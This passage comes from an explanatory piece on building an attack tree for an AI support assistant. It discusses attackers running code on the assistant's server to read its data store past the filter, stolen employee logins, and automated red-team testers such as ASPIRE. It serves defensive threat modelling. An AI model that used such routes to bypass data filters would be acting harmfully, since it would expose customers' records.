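There may also be more flaws to repair. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code on the affected machine. The support assistant's tree has no leaf for an attacker running code on the assistant's server, who might read the store directly with the server's permissions, bypassing the filter.

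Cheaper attacks don't necessarily lead to proportionally more thefts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that many attackers get in without exploiting a flaw. It cites Verizon's figures, in which exploited flaws account for 20% of breaches, stolen or misused logins for 22% and phishing for 16%. In the security company Mandiant's cases, exploited flaws are the most common method, at 33%. An analyst can't use these percentages as leaf probabilities, because they describe successful breaches and so reflect how often attackers try each method as well as how often it works. But they are a good reason to add a leaf for a stolen employee login, which may give access to more records than a $20 customer account.

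Defenders can get the same skilled work from a tester like ASPIRE. A company testing its own assistant can give the tester a full description of the tools and let it fail as often as necessary without raising an alarm. An outside attacker usually has neither advantage. Riley reports that autonomous attack systems leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. In the tree, good monitoring would reduce the attacker's chance of success on every route after the first failed attempt.
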